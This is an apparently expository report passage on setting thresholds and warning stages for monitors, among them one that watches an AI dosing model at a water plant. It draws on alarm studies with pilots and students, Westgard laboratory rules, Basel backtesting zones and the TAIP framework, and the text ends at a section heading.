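A monitor that alerts whenever any criterion fails gives a false alert whenever any one of its checks does. The Airbus Helicopters weight estimator, for example, has 14 input parameters to check. If each check gives a false alert on 1 percent of sound cases and the checks are independent, the monitor gives a false alert on 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13 percent, of them. Suppose 0.1 percent of cases are unsound and the monitor alerts on 95 percent of those. The predictive value of an alert is then less than 1 percent, compared with 9 percent for a single check with the same hit rate.

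Parameters such as flow and turbidity are rarely independent, so some of their false alerts will coincide and the total false-alert rate will be below 13 percent. Designers can measure this rate by running all the checks over past data from normal operation.

Designers can make each check stricter, but keeping the total false-alert rate at 1 percent requires a rate of about 0.07 percent per check. If the spreads are bell-shaped, that lowers each check's hit rate from 95 to 78 percent. Designers could instead require two criteria to fail before the monitor alerts, which cuts the total false-alert rate to 0.8 percent. But only the forecast error failed on the rainy morning at the water plant, so under that rule the monitor would have shown green all day. Dropping criteria that seldom catch anything is usually better, because each criterion adds false alerts even if it adds no hits.

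### The fail-safe argument

Most designers of safety systems resolve the trade-off by setting thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, which minimizes missed events by accepting an alarm at the slightest deviation. The argument for it is strong when a miss does far more harm than a false alert. A missed crack in an airplane wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alert takes one plane out of service for an inspection. The rule requires a lower evidence ratio when a miss is more harmful, so it often leads to the fail-safe approach.

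Designers who consider only misses set the threshold too low. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alerts, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. They also describe how the FAA once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the alarms seriously distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Because the threshold was low, the airlines lost the use of the devices entirely. A single plane circling the field after a wind-shear alarm can strain controllers at a busy airport for several hours.

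The fail-safe rule also assumes that operators act on every alert, but operators who have seen many false alerts may stop acting on them, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A limit of 7.5 percent catches 90 percent of unsound doses with one false alert a day, and a limit of 9 percent catches 69 percent with about one false alert a week. If operators acted on every alert, the lower limit would be much safer. If they acted on 60 percent of alerts at the lower limit and 90 percent at the higher one, they would catch 54 percent of unsound doses at the lower limit and 62 percent at the higher. The fail-safe argument therefore depends on how operators behave after weeks of false alerts, which designers seldom measure before they set the threshold.

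How people respond to alerts depends partly on how easily they can check them. In laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues, when half or fewer of the alarms were correct and participants had no way to check them, most participants ignored many of them. This was much less common when participants had other data to check alarms against. The water plant can use a lower threshold than a plant without a laboratory, because its operator can find out within the hour whether an alert is right.

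### An experiment with student pilots

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested whether an aid that produces more false alerts than misses serves people better than one that produces equal numbers of each. The alerts concerned other aircraft, so the study is evidence about alerts to events in the world, not alerts about an AI.

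Each student pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for flying the plane. A small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft, with a new one appearing every 10 seconds. An aid alerted the pilot when it predicted that an aircraft would pass too close. The pilot then had to decide whether the conflict was real and, if so, click the aircraft to reroute it. Each condition lasted about 14 minutes and included 80 aircraft, roughly half of them on a conflicting path.

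Twelve pilots used an aid that made 10 misses and 10 false alerts in 80 aircraft. In a second experiment, another twelve used an aid that made 4 misses and 16 false alerts. Both aids were right on 75 percent of the aircraft, so they differed mainly in their threshold.

| | Equal misses and false alerts | Four false alerts per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's sensitivity (d′), two-state alert | 1.33 | 1.54 |
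| Pilots' sensitivity (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error | 274 | 245 |

The pilots whose aid gave more false alerts were far better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and they also steered about 11 percent more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better steering to reliance, since pilots who expected few misses could leave the traffic display alone while the aid was silent. The extra false alerts slowed responses by about a second when the steering task was easy, but there was no overall difference in response time.

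The experiments also varied the form of the alert. In the first, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with a spoken alert than with a color change in the display border (2.14 against 1.37), and their steering was no worse. With the aid that gave more false alerts, this advantage almost disappeared and spoken alerts slightly disturbed steering. An intermediate "maybe" alert gave no general benefit in either experiment.

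Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in tolerating more false alerts than misses. The steering result supports this fairly well, but the gain in detection is harder to interpret because it is much larger than the small difference between the aids could explain. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to become obvious, but concede that the gain remains somewhat unexplained. The two groups were also small and took part in separate experiments.

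The base rate is the larger problem for anyone designing a monitor. With about half the aircraft on a conflicting path, 70 percent of the alerts in the second experiment were correct. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about systems where the figure is well below 50 percent. The pilots could also check a false alert with a glance at the traffic display, whereas the water plant's operator has to wait for a jar test. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, many false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, so lowering the threshold evidently stops helping at some point.

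### Should operators set the threshold themselves?

Operators often know things the designers did not. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues mention a cook who wants a less sensitive smoke alarm while frying, and pediatric wards where normal heart rates depend on the child's age. An operator at the water plant who sees a storm coming has an equally good reason to want a tighter limit.

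To find out whether people can set alert thresholds well, Botzer and colleagues asked engineering students to accept or reject products in a simulated factory based only on a red or green signal. The students set the signal's threshold themselves and could change it after every ten products. They knew how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each kind of error. One group received no further information, a second saw the hit rate and false-alert rate for each threshold they considered, and a third saw the predictive values.

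When the costs changed, students generally moved the threshold in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. In the first experiment, with 72 students, false alerts cost 2.4 times as much as misses under one set of costs, and the reverse was true under the other. Switching between them should have changed the required evidence ratio almost sixfold, but the students changed it by a factor of less than 1.7. No kind of information helped.

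Seeing predictive values helped students adjust their thresholds when faults became more or less common, and they adjusted almost as much as they should have. They lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 11.8 for students without extra information. A second experiment with 57 students gave a similar result. But students who saw predictive values seem to have aimed for a value of about 95 percent on one kind of signal and 80 to 85 percent on the other, and mostly disregarded the costs. Such targets make little sense at a base rate of 0.1 percent, where an alert with a well-set threshold is usually wrong.

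These students had an easier task than a plant operator, who has no table of costs and can only guess the base rate. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analyze what users need to set a threshold correctly and conclude that users are unlikely to choose adequate settings. Users have trouble collecting the information they need, and they have trouble working out the correct setting, especially because they react strongly to false alerts.

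The water plant shows how serious the second obstacle is. With one independent check an hour and a base rate of 0.1 percent, about nine unsound doses occur in a year. A monitor that catches 95 percent of them misses one about every two years, and one that catches 85 percent misses one or two a year. No operator could learn from experience which monitor the plant has, particularly as a miss leaves no trace unless someone orders a jar test. But false alerts arrive every day, so an operator who goes by experience will keep loosening the limit and will see nothing go wrong for a long time.

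People also set thresholds very differently. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s that took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound or electrical test displays. Each technician decided how much evidence was enough to report a crack. The share of sound specimens reported as cracked ranged from zero to almost all. Shift workers who each adjust the same monitor would create a similar problem, since the meaning of a green light would change between shifts.

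Operators can still contribute what they know without choosing the threshold. At the water plant, the operator could tell the monitor that a storm is coming, and the software would apply a limit the chemists had worked out for storms. If the plant does let operators change the limit directly, the screen should show how many unsound doses the new setting would have missed over the past year and how many false alerts it would have raised. To count the missed doses, the plant would need regular jar tests, including on days when every light is green.

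## How should the intermediate and critical thresholds be spaced?

At the water plant, the warning comes on when forecast error passes 8 percent, and the advice disappears at 10. Designers can derive the upper limit from costs and base rates, but they need a separate basis for the gap below it. They can use the time the operator needs to respond, or how rarely a sound model's error reaches the warning limit.

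The time calculation comes from alarms about industrial processes. The best-documented probability rules come from clinical laboratories and bank supervision, where alerts are about a measuring method or a model, much like alerts about an AI.

### Placing the warning by time

Process plants put an alarm some way short of the dangerous value. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm as generally starting when a measurement passes a set value on its way to an undesirable or unsafe one. The head start it needs depends on how fast the measurement can move and how long the response takes:

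warning level = limit − fastest drift × (detection time + operator response time + time for the action to work)

Suppose a plant's forecast error can rise by 0.2 percentage points a minute. The monitor checks it every five minutes, the operator may need another five to react, and the action takes ten. The error can rise by 4 points in those 20 minutes, so if the critical threshold is 10 percent, the warning threshold should be 6 percent.

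When the alert is about an AI, nobody at the water plant can reduce the model's forecast error during a storm. The operator can only find a dose another way before the advice disappears, so the last term is the time that takes. A jar test takes the plant's laboratory 50 minutes. At 0.2 points a minute, the error would rise from zero to the limit in that time, so no warning could come early enough. The ten minutes are for a faster method, such as measuring the organic matter in the raw water and looking up the dose that suited similar water before.

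On the rainy morning the error rose much more slowly, from 8 to 10.2 percent in 45 minutes, or about 0.05 points a minute. Even so, the jar test result came five minutes after the halt. A warning at 7.5 percent would have left just enough time.

The fastest drift is the hardest number to get right, because the steepest rise in a plant's records may not be the steepest possible. At this plant, the monitor's hour-long average slows the rise. If individual forecasts suddenly became 12 points worse, the average would climb by 12/60, or 0.2 points, a minute. A raw sensor value isn't averaged, so when a sensor fails outright, its reading can jump past the warning level and the limit at once, leaving the operator no time to respond however far apart they are.

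Operators may fail to respond even when they have enough time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, count alarms among the means of reducing risk in a process plant, but an alarm reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, operator action typically fails once in every ten times it is needed, and once in a hundred at best. The plant therefore still needs the critical state as a backup, however early the warning comes.

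### Placing the warning by probability

A control chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, plots repeated measurements of something that should stay constant, with lines at two and three standard deviations on either side of the average. If the measurements follow a bell curve and nothing is wrong, about one in 22 falls outside the two-deviation lines and about one in 370 outside the three-deviation lines. Designers who set the warning threshold at two standard deviations and the critical threshold at three therefore know how often each will give a false alarm.

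The one-in-22 rate of false flags is too high for some uses and fine for others. *BeadWatch* describes quality-control software for laboratories that match organ donors with recipients. The software flags results beyond two standard deviations, and its developers accept the false flags because each one prompts a person to check the result rather than rejecting it automatically.

The water plant's limits fit the same scheme. If forecast error on sound doses averages 4 percent with a standard deviation of 2, the warning at 8 percent is two deviations above average and the critical limit at 10 percent is three above. Only high errors matter, so the plant uses only the upper side of the chart, which halves the false-alert rates to about one check in 44 for the warning and one in 740 for the critical limit. With one independent check an hour, the plant would get a false warning roughly every two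 days and a false critical state about once a month.

Wide limits can miss real changes. If the model's average error rate rose to 8 percent, only about one reading in six would exceed 10 percent.

### The Westgard rules

Clinical laboratories face this problem with every batch of tests, or run. Alongside the patients' samples, they measure control samples with known expected values. If the control results are too far from those values, the laboratory rejects the run and holds back the patients' results.

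Laboratories used to reject a run whenever one control fell outside two standard deviations. Westgard calculates in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* that this rule rejects 9 percent of good runs with two controls per run, about 14 percent with three, and almost 18 percent with four. Limits at three standard deviations reject only about 1 percent of good runs, but they can miss medically important errors.

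In 1981 James Westgard and three colleagues published a set of rules that turned the two-deviation limit from a reason to reject into a reason to look:

| Rule | Control results that trigger it | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2s | One beyond 2 standard deviations | Checks the other rules |
| 1:3s | One beyond 3 | Rejects the run |
| 2:2s | Two in a row beyond the same 2-deviation limit | Rejects the run |
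| R:4s | One above +2 and one below −2 in the same run | Rejects the run |
| 4:1s | Four in a row beyond the same 1-deviation limit | Rejects the run |
| 10:x | Ten in a row on the same side of the average | Rejects the run |

If a warning comes on and no other rule is broken, the technician carries on. If another rule is broken, the WHO instructs laboratories in its training material to stop using the method, correct the problem, and retest the patients' samples and the controls.

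The follow-up rules work because two controls in a row rarely exceed the same limit by chance. When nothing is wrong, about one pair in a thousand exceeds the same two-standard-deviation limit, compared with one in four when the instrument has drifted by two standard deviations. The full set of rules rejects roughly 2 to 6 percent of good runs, according to Sten Westgard (2025) in *When is it time to Wean yourself off Warning Rules?*.

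Most laboratories in a survey summarized by Thermo Fisher (2025), which sells control materials, still rejected runs at the warning limit of two standard deviations. Some of them used that limit both to warn and to reject. A third of the laboratories reported being "out of control" at least once a day, up from about 23 percent in 2021.

Other laboratories respond to a warning by repeating the control, which Sten Westgard (2025) criticizes in *What we get rong about Westgard Rules*. An instrument that has drifted by two standard deviations gives a control result inside the limit about half the time, so a technician who repeats the control until it passes will soon accept a bad run.

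Dropping the two-deviation limit cuts the number of alarms sharply. *Applying sigma metrics to assess quality control processes* reports that a blood-screening laboratory recorded 111 out-of-control events in three months under its existing warning and rejection rules. A single limit at three deviations would have produced 15. The comparison does not show how many of the other 96 events marked real problems.

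Whether a warning rule helps depends on how far normal operation is from an error that matters. Sten Westgard measures this distance in standard deviations, or "sigmas". At six sigmas, a single three-deviation limit catches nearly every important error, and a warning rule only adds noise. At four, a warning for eight results in a row on one side of the average catches about 8 percent more errors but causes 1 percent more false rejections. At three, a laboratory needs every rule for rejecting runs, so none is left for warnings. At the water plant, forecast errors on unsound doses average three deviations above those on sound ones, which leaves little room for a warning.

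### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors also use three states, and they attach a penalty to the middle one. Every day, a bank's risk model estimates a trading loss, called value-at-risk, that the actual loss should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors should count exceptions over 250 trading days and sort the total into a green, yellow or red zone.

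The zones rest on the binomial distribution. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding these up gives the chance that an accurate model has at most a given number of exceptions:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance of this many or fewer | Increase in capital multiplier |
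|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.22% (for four) | 0 |
| Yellow | 5 | 95.88% | 0.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 98.63% | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 99.60% | 0.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 99.89% | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 99.97% | 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 99.99% (for ten) | 1.00 |

Yellow begins at the first exception count whose cumulative chance reaches 95 percent, and red at the first to reach 99.99 percent. An accurate model leaves green 10.8 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent, because the 95.88 percent cumulative chance at five exceptions includes models with exactly five, which are already in yellow. It reaches red about 0.03 percent of the time.

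The Committee rejected a single threshold because none could separate good models from bad ones. A model that covers 97 percent of days produces three times as many exceptions as it should, yet a year of data often fails to expose it:

| Reject the model at | Accurate model (99%) wrongly rejected | 98% model wrongly accepted | 97% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
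| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Each zone leads to a different response. A bank must hold capital, its own money set aside against losses, equal to at least a multiple of its value-at-risk. In 1996 the multiple started at 3. It stays at 3 in the green zone and generally rises to 4 automatically in the red zone.

In the yellow zone, the supervisor raises the bank's capital multiple unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The increases roughly offset the shortfall in coverage that the number of exceptions implies. Five exceptions in 250 days means 98 percent coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99 percent loss is about 1.14 times the 98 percent loss, so raising the multiple from 3 to 3.40 roughly restores 99 percent coverage.

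A yellow result also prompts the bank to look for causes. The Committee asks banks to document every exception and suggests sorting them by explanation, such as a calculation error, an imprecise model, bad luck or trades made after the estimate. A computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225 is a more serious problem than a burst of market volatility that nearly all models would have missed.

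The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2022, keeps the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. Its multiplier rises from 1.50 in green to 2.00 in red, the same one-third increase as the earlier rise from 3 to 4.

The assumption that days are independent is weak, because one sudden change in the markets can cause all ten exceptions. The Committee would allow a milder response in that case, but only under the most extraordinary circumstances. A single storm can likewise cause many forecast errors at the water plant.

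The plant could copy the method for its jar tests. Suppose it accepts one unsound dose in 20 and checks its last 50 jar tests. An accurate model would again average 2.5 failures, and the Committee's rule gives the same boundaries, with a warning at five failures and a critical state at ten. This would catch a model that has slowly worsened, but it would be too slow to help on the morning of a storm.

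### When time and probability disagree

For the plant's forecast-error criterion, the time calculation puts the warning at 6 percent and the control chart puts it at 8:

| Warning level | False warnings on sound doses | Lead time if error rises 0.2 points a minute | Lead time at 0.05 points a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Nearly four a day | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 8% | One every two days | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

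A warning threshold of 8 percent gives the warning too late when drift is fastest. A threshold of 6 percent is only one standard deviation above the average, so 16 percent of sound readings would trigger the warning, which could lead operators to ignore it (the cry-wolf effect).

Waiting for confirmation, as the Westgard rules do, doesn't solve the problem. Requiring four readings in a row above 6 percent would remove most of the false warnings. But the fourth reading comes 15 minutes after the first, and by then a fast-rising error has reached 9 percent and most of the operator's time to respond is gone.

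The designers would do better to shorten the response. If the monitor checked every minute and the screen showed the fallback dose beside the warning, the operator might need only ten minutes in all, and a warning at 8 percent would be early enough. They could also make the criterion less noisy. If the standard deviation of the error were 1 point instead of 2, a level of 6 percent would be two standard deviations above average. Or they could use 6 percent during heavy rain and 8 percent the rest of the time, provided that forecasts suddenly get worse only when the river is changing.

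Lowering the critical limit makes the conflict worse. Serious harm from missed errors can justify a limit of 7.5 percent, but the time calculation then gives a warning level of 3.5 percent. That is below the average error on sound doses, so the warning would be on about 60 percent of the time.

The methods can also differ in the other direction. If the error never rose faster than 0.02 points a minute, a warning at 9.6 percent would give at least 20 minutes of notice. A warning at 8 percent would cause almost nine times as many false alarms, and the extra notice would serve no purpose.

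Spacing the thresholds by time works better when a quantity changes gradually, its maximum speed is known, and the operator's response takes time, as when river turbidity climbs toward the edge of the model's training range. Designers should still check the result against normal variation, because an intermediate threshold inside the normal range will mostly produce false warnings. Spacing by probability works better when evidence accumulates case by case, as with failed jar tests or a bank's exceptions, because there is no drift speed to put into the formula. Under either method, a reading that hovers around the intermediate threshold will switch the warning on and off unless designers add hysteresis.

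### Why each state needs its own action

The time formula includes how long the operator's action takes, so a designer who has not decided what the operator should do at the warning has no basis for setting the warning threshold at 6 percent rather than 9.

Engineers who manage industrial alarms define an alarm partly by the response it requires. Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010) quotes the ISA-18.2 standard, which defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a response", and concludes that a condition needing no response should have no alarm. Under guidance from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024), engineers determine an alarm's set point, consequence, operator action and priority in the same review. *Plug holes in swiss cheese model* (2017), an article on human factors in chemical plants, describes a similar review that also documents the time to respond for each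 alarm.

A warning threshold can lose its purpose when software takes over the action it prompts. In 1981, technicians plotted results on graph paper. To avoid checking every rule for every point, they checked the rules only when a point fell more than two standard deviations from the mean. Software now checks all the rules every time, so the two-deviation warning no longer prompts any action, and Sten Westgard recommends dropping it.

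He also describes a laboratory that still uses the warning. It runs about 900 controls and gets about 100 warnings a day, which five technicians review, or some 36,400 reviews a year. In his view, staff who keep such rules because they feel exposed without them are practicing quality control as therapy.

Some warnings are useful because they prompt a separate task. Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* cites an arrangement in which the laboratory performs preventive maintenance, without rejecting the run, after four consecutive results beyond one standard deviation or ten consecutive results on one side of the mean.

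A recent framework for AI systems is less clear about its middle state. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes software that continuously combines test results about an AI system into one score and shows managers the score as a color. Green means the system meets the required confidence level. Red means it has breached the organization's risk limits and "requires corrective action". Amber means a deviation within acceptable limits that "may require monitoring".

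Their own example raises doubts about whether an amber status is useful. A daily test checks whether a deployed model's performance has drifted too far. A score of 0.90 or more is green, 0.80 to 0.90 is amber, and anything lower is red. The test runs whatever the color, so a manager told to monitor an amber system would only be doing what is already done when it is green.

Lupo and colleagues set a required success rate for each risk, separate from the threshold between green and amber, and a lower rate creates an obligation to fix the problem. The required rate is 0.95 in their example, which has only one risk, so that risk's score is also the overall score. A green score between 0.90 and 0.95 therefore creates the same obligation as an amber score, and moving from green to amber does not change what anyone must do.

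The same thing happens in the larger example, an office assistant at a fictional firm. Automated attacks got past the assistant's defenses in 3 of 10 attempts, and the part of the assessment covering such attacks scored 0.77 against a required 0.80. The overall score was 81.8 percent, above the board's threshold of 80 percent, so the result was "Green with Exceptions" and the firm had to make a repair. Under the bands in the first example, the same score would have been amber, and the firm would have had to make the same repair.

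Lupo and colleagues can reasonably reply that the color summarizes many tests for managers, who mostly need to know where to look, and that the exceptions keep the failures visible. A color can help sort a long list of systems, but for amber to be a warning, it must require an action that green does not. The firm could switch from daily to hourly testing, or require a named person to decide within a week whether to retrain the model. Basel's yellow zone meets this requirement, since a bank that enters it must explain its exceptions and usually hold more capital.

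The water plant's forecast-error warning passes as well, because it sends the operator to the laboratory for a second dose.

The operator needs no intermediate warning for the plant's 60-second limit on the age of sensor readings. A warning at 30 seconds would leave 30 seconds before the limit, too little time for anyone to inspect a network cable. The software can use that time to request the reading again.

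## How many warning states help operators decide?

Each state on the water plant's display is another signal the operator must learn and interpret, so it is worth including only if it improves decisions. Psychologists have tested whether additional states help by comparing alarms with two, three, four or five states. These alarms warned of conditions in the world, such as a faulty product or a knife in a bag, so the results apply to alerts about an AI only by analogy.

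### Probability, severity and nearness

A likelihood alarm has several stages, each corresponding to a different probability that the event is present. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, credit the idea to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988). In the 1988 experiment, people did a tracking task while an automated monitor watched a small numerical display for them and used a color or a synthetic voice to show how likely a signal was. The graded alarm helped people divide their attention, but the experiment had only four participants.

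Designers usually build a three-stage likelihood alarm by keeping the low threshold of an ordinary two-state alarm and adding a higher one. Every reading that used to turn the light red still triggers an alert, but the weaker ones now turn it amber. Red alerts are then correct more often than the old alarm's alerts were, and amber alerts are correct less often.

Many displays use amber and red to show something other than how likely a problem is. On a severity scale, amber stands for a minor consequence and red for a serious one. On an urgency scale, amber means there is still time to act. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, distinguish likelihood alarms from collision warnings, which track a changing quantity and show how much time remains. They doubt that the three-level traffic alert tested by Wickens and Colcombe, which brought no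 benefit over two levels, was a likelihood alarm, because its levels reflected the distance between aircraft.

The scales can also conflict. Suppose one sensor shows for certain that a filter is slightly clogged, and another indicates a one-in-ten chance of a chlorine leak. A severity scale would make the filter amber and the leak red, while a probability scale would do the reverse. An operator who sees an unlabeled amber light can't tell whether it means a small problem or an uncertain one.

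The water plant's warning shows neither severity nor probability. It shows how near the forecast error is to its limit, and the chance that the dose is unsound depends on the weather as well. With the error distributions and base rates used earlier to choose the threshold (0.1 percent of doses unsound in dry weather, 5 percent in storms), the predictive value of each state is:

| State | Dry weather | Storm |
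|---|---|---|
| Intermediate warning (error of 8 to 10%) | 1.6% | 46% |
| Critical (error above 10%) | 27% | 95% |

A warning during a storm is more likely to be right than a critical state in dry weather. If the plant labeled the two states "possibly unsound" and "probably unsound", the labels would be wrong for most of the year.

### Three stages against two

Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Participants used subtraction to work out how much of each chemical to order while an alarm system inspected a container of finished product every eight seconds. After each inspection result, participants decided whether to click a repair button. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty.

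The two systems raised alerts on the same 68 of 100 containers. The binary system showed red for all 68, and 43 percent of these alerts were correct. The three-stage system gave 16 red alerts, of which 88 percent were correct, and 52 amber alerts, of which 29 percent were correct.

When participants had no way to check an alert, those with the binary system repaired the container after about 70 percent of alarms. Those with the three-stage system repaired it after 99 percent of red alarms but only 31 percent of amber warnings. They ignored more alerts in total than the binary group, but most of the alerts they ignored were false, and they completed more orders.

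Ignoring the amber light was sensible because 30 percent of all containers were faulty, and a container with an amber light was no more likely to be faulty than one taken at random from the line. The red and green lights were informative, and the green light was wrong for only about one container in 32.

Wiczorek and Manzey's response rates support their claim that a three-stage alarm reduces unnecessary repairs, but not their claim that it reduces missed faults. Unnecessary repairs fell from about 27 per 100 containers with the binary system to 13 with the three-stage one. Both systems flagged 29 of the 30 faulty containers, and the response rates imply that people repaired about 20 of them with the binary system and 18 or 19 with the three-stage one.

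### A fourth stage

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk used nearly the same simulation to ask whether a fourth stage would help further. They divided 44 students among a binary, a three-stage and a four-stage system. The four-stage system split the weak warnings into amber ones, with the message that the product's molecular weight was "probably too high", and yellow ones, with "potentially too high". The students first practiced on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then learned the true predictive value of each stage. In the main run they again saw 100 containers, and each system raised 68 alerts:

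| System | Stage | Alerts | Correct alerts | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with the four-stage system repaired a container after only one in 34 yellow warnings. They treated yellow much like green and amber much like red, so they used the system almost as if it had two stages.

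They also made the fewest wrong decisions, and the binary group made the most. The gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The numbers of missed faults and completed orders did not differ significantly between the three systems.

Wiczorek and colleagues saw two possible explanations for this pattern. The four-stage group may have done better because its alarm had more stages, or because its middle threshold was better placed than the two-state alarm's only threshold. If threshold placement was the cause, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold should do just as well.

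In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared the same three kinds of system with a conservative binary alarm, set at the middle threshold of the four-stage system. This alarm turned red for about 34 of every 100 containers, and about 69 percent of those alerts were correct. It missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the ordinary binary alarm missed only one.

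Although the conservative alarm stayed silent for some faults, the people using it missed significantly fewer faults than any other group. They all made repairs when it showed red and none when it showed green, so they all made the same number of errors. Most people with the ordinary binary alarm responded to some of its alarms and ignored others, and they missed more faults this way than the conservative alarm missed by staying silent. In the four-stage group, 10 of 14 people responded to at most a tenth of the weakest warnings. The three-stage system was not significantly better than the ordinary binary alarm on any measure.

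Based on these results, Zirk and colleagues recommend conservative two-state alarms for people who have several tasks and cannot check an alarm. They expect designers to resist, because a developer could be blamed for an accident that the alarm was set not to signal, and they suggest the four-stage system as a compromise. They also note that a high threshold does less harm when a problem grows over time, as many medical problems do, because the alarm comes late instead of never. The same reasoning applies to a model that gets steadily worse, but not to a sensor that fails for ten minutes.

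### What the payoffs rewarded

In both experiments, participants lost two points for a missed fault and two for an unnecessary repair. Under the cost rule for thresholds, repairing therefore loses fewer points on average than ignoring an alarm when the alarm's predictive value is above 50 percent. Only 43 percent of the ordinary binary system's alarms were correct, so the best strategy was to ignore them all. That would have produced 30 errors per 100 containers, all misses. Repairing after every alarm would have produced 40 errors, 39 of them unnecessary repairs and one a miss.

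The other systems all allowed the same, better result. Repairing only on red gives 18 errors with either the three-stage or the four-stage system. Repairing on amber as well in the four-stage system changes nothing, because amber was right exactly half the time. The conservative binary alarm also gives about 18. The students' average repairs in the 2014 experiment imply roughly 36 errors with the binary system, 23 with the three-stage system and 19 with the four-stage system. Although the fourth stage didn't make a better result possible, it made the best strategy easier to see, since students no longer repaired a dozen containers in response to a warning that was usually wrong.

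If a miss cost ten times as much as a false alert, as it easily could where safety is at stake, the break-even point would fall to 9 percent, and even the yellow warnings, which were right 18 percent of the time, would be worth a repair. The best strategy would be to answer all 68 alerts whatever their color. The table gives the total cost per 100 containers, counting an unnecessary repair as 1 and a miss as 10:

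| Behavior | Unnecessary repairs | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm, all alerts answered | 39 | 1 | 49 |
| Binary alarm, answered as the students did | 22 | 14 | 160 |
| Four-stage alarm, answered as the students did | 9 | 10 | 107 |
| Conservative binary alarm, all alerts answered | 11 | 7 | 81 |

Whether the conservative alarm is safer than the ordinary one therefore depends on how operators respond when misses matter more. The ordinary alarm is much safer if they answer every alert, but the conservative alarm is safer by an even larger margin if they keep ignoring almost half of them. The Berlin experiments don't show which is more likely, because they never varied the penalties. In the factory simulation by Botzer and colleagues, students faced changing penalties and adjusted only partly, and operators probably would too. But a plant can also have a procedure that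 requires operators to answer every alert, which the Berlin participants did not have.

The red stage also looks more accurate because the base rate of faults is high. If one container in a thousand were faulty instead of 30 in a hundred, a red warning that the weight was "too high" would be right 1.6 percent of the time instead of 88. People would be unlikely to keep acting on nearly all such warnings.

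### A fifth stage

In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) gave 48 people an alarm with three, four or five stages. The participants did three tasks at once and lost two cents for each wrong decision about a container. The detailed results are in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Europe Chapter* (de Waard, Sauer and colleagues, 2015).

With the three-stage alarm, people answered 99 percent of red alarms and 17 percent of warnings, which were correct a quarter of the time. The four-stage alarm added an orange warning that was correct 55 percent of the time, and people answered it 97 percent of the time, as often as they answered red alarms. In the 2014 experiment, students answered only two-thirds of the amber warnings, which were correct 50 percent of the time. The orange warnings were correct only five percentage points more often than the amber ones,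 but that put them just above the break-even point of 50 percent.

The four-stage group repaired more faulty containers than the three-stage group (26.3 versus 17.6 percent of all alerts), but also more sound ones (18.2 versus 9.3 percent). That is about one extra unnecessary repair for each extra fault repaired, which is no gain if missed faults and unnecessary repairs are penalized equally. Balaud and Manzey argue that the extra faults matter more because most real alarms guard against events that have serious consequences if missed.

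Adding a fifth stage changed almost nothing. The five-stage group made 26.4 percent correct and 18.3 percent unnecessary repairs, and the number of stages did not affect workload ratings or the other two tasks. Balaud and Manzey conclude that four stages is best. Their experiment did not include a two-state alarm with a threshold below the orange stage, however, and results from Zirk and colleagues suggest that such an alarm might have done at least as well. In an experiment by Shurtleff (1991), which Zirk and colleagues summarize, people identified shapes as friend or foe with the help of an alarm. People did better with four-stage and eight-stage alarms than with a two-state alarm, but no graded alarm did better than another.

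### Graded advice on X-ray images

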